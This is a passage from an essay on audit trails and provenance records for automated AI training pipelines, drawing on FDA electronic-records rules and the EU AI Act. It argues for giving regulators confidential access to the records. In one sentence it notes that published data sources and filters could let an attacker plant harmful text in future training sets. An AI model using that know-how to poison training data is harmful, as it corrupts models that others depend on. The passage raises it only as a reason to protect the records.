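A change to a record may be an honest correction of a typing error. But changes must not obscure earlier entries, so an inspector can see the change and ask for the original reading from the instrument. Many experiment trackers would not meet this requirement because they let users overwrite entries.

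The other requirements support the audit trail. The company must check that its software works reliably and can detect altered records, limit access to authorised people, and be able to give the FDA complete copies of records in both readable and electronic form. It also needs written policies that hold people responsible for actions taken under their electronic signatures.

The requirement that the computer record changes "independently" is especially useful for an automated pipeline. If the operator is an AI agent, it means the harness should write the audit trail. Personal responsibility is harder to apply to an agent because a company can't discipline one, so a named person would have to answer for whatever the agent does with its credentials.

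The rule hasn't worked perfectly in its almost three decades. In 2003 the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement. The FDA Group's *Audit trail requirements in electronic GxP systems* quotes the agency's reminder that companies still had to follow other rules on dates, the order of events and changes to records. Buta, writing for a pharmaceutical engineering society, calls the requirement one of the most poorly implemented in the field, because many teams think a list of names and times is enough.

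An audit trail also starts only when someone enters a record. If a technician repeats a test until it passes and enters only the last result, the earlier failures don't appear in the trail. Similarly, if a pipeline logged only its winning candidate, the trail would omit the rejected ones.

### Publication or confidential access

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. A competitor could follow Candidate 17's full record as a recipe for about $30, except for the private chats. An attacker could also use a list of data sources and filters to work out where to plant harmful text so that it ends up in the next training set. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence for a similar reason.

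Cost is a weaker objection for an automated pipeline, because automatic recording would add only about $8 to the weekend's GPU bill. The EU postponed its rules partly because compliance was proving more expensive than expected, but much of that work is writing and assessment. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, which reviews 44 studies, describes software that turns legal requirements into automatic checks and blocks a model that lacks a verifiable origin. Few of the studies tested such tools in realistic use, and the tools rarely combined training records, monitoring and human decisions into complete evidence of compliance, so the potential savings are still uncertain.

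The case for publishing records is that outsiders can find things that neither the company nor a regulator looks for. Gurioli and colleagues argue, for example, that when a model copies someone's code, the author can be credited and the licence respected only if the developer is open about the training data. Outsiders found the apparent error in Pythia's documentation because they knew which data the model had seen and in what order.

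A compromise is to show the full record to a regulator or an appointed auditor without publishing it. The FDA can copy a drug company's audit trails, and the AI Act requires authorities to protect any trade secrets they receive under Article 53. This seems best for most lineage records, because a regulator can see the support chats and the exact settings without revealing them to competitors.

This arrangement requires the public to trust the regulator, and the regulator to have staff who can read a training log. The European Union's 2026 regulation calls for the AI Office to have enough money and expert staff but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. None of these laws requires a company to publish a hash of the full record at release, which would let the regulator detect later changes.
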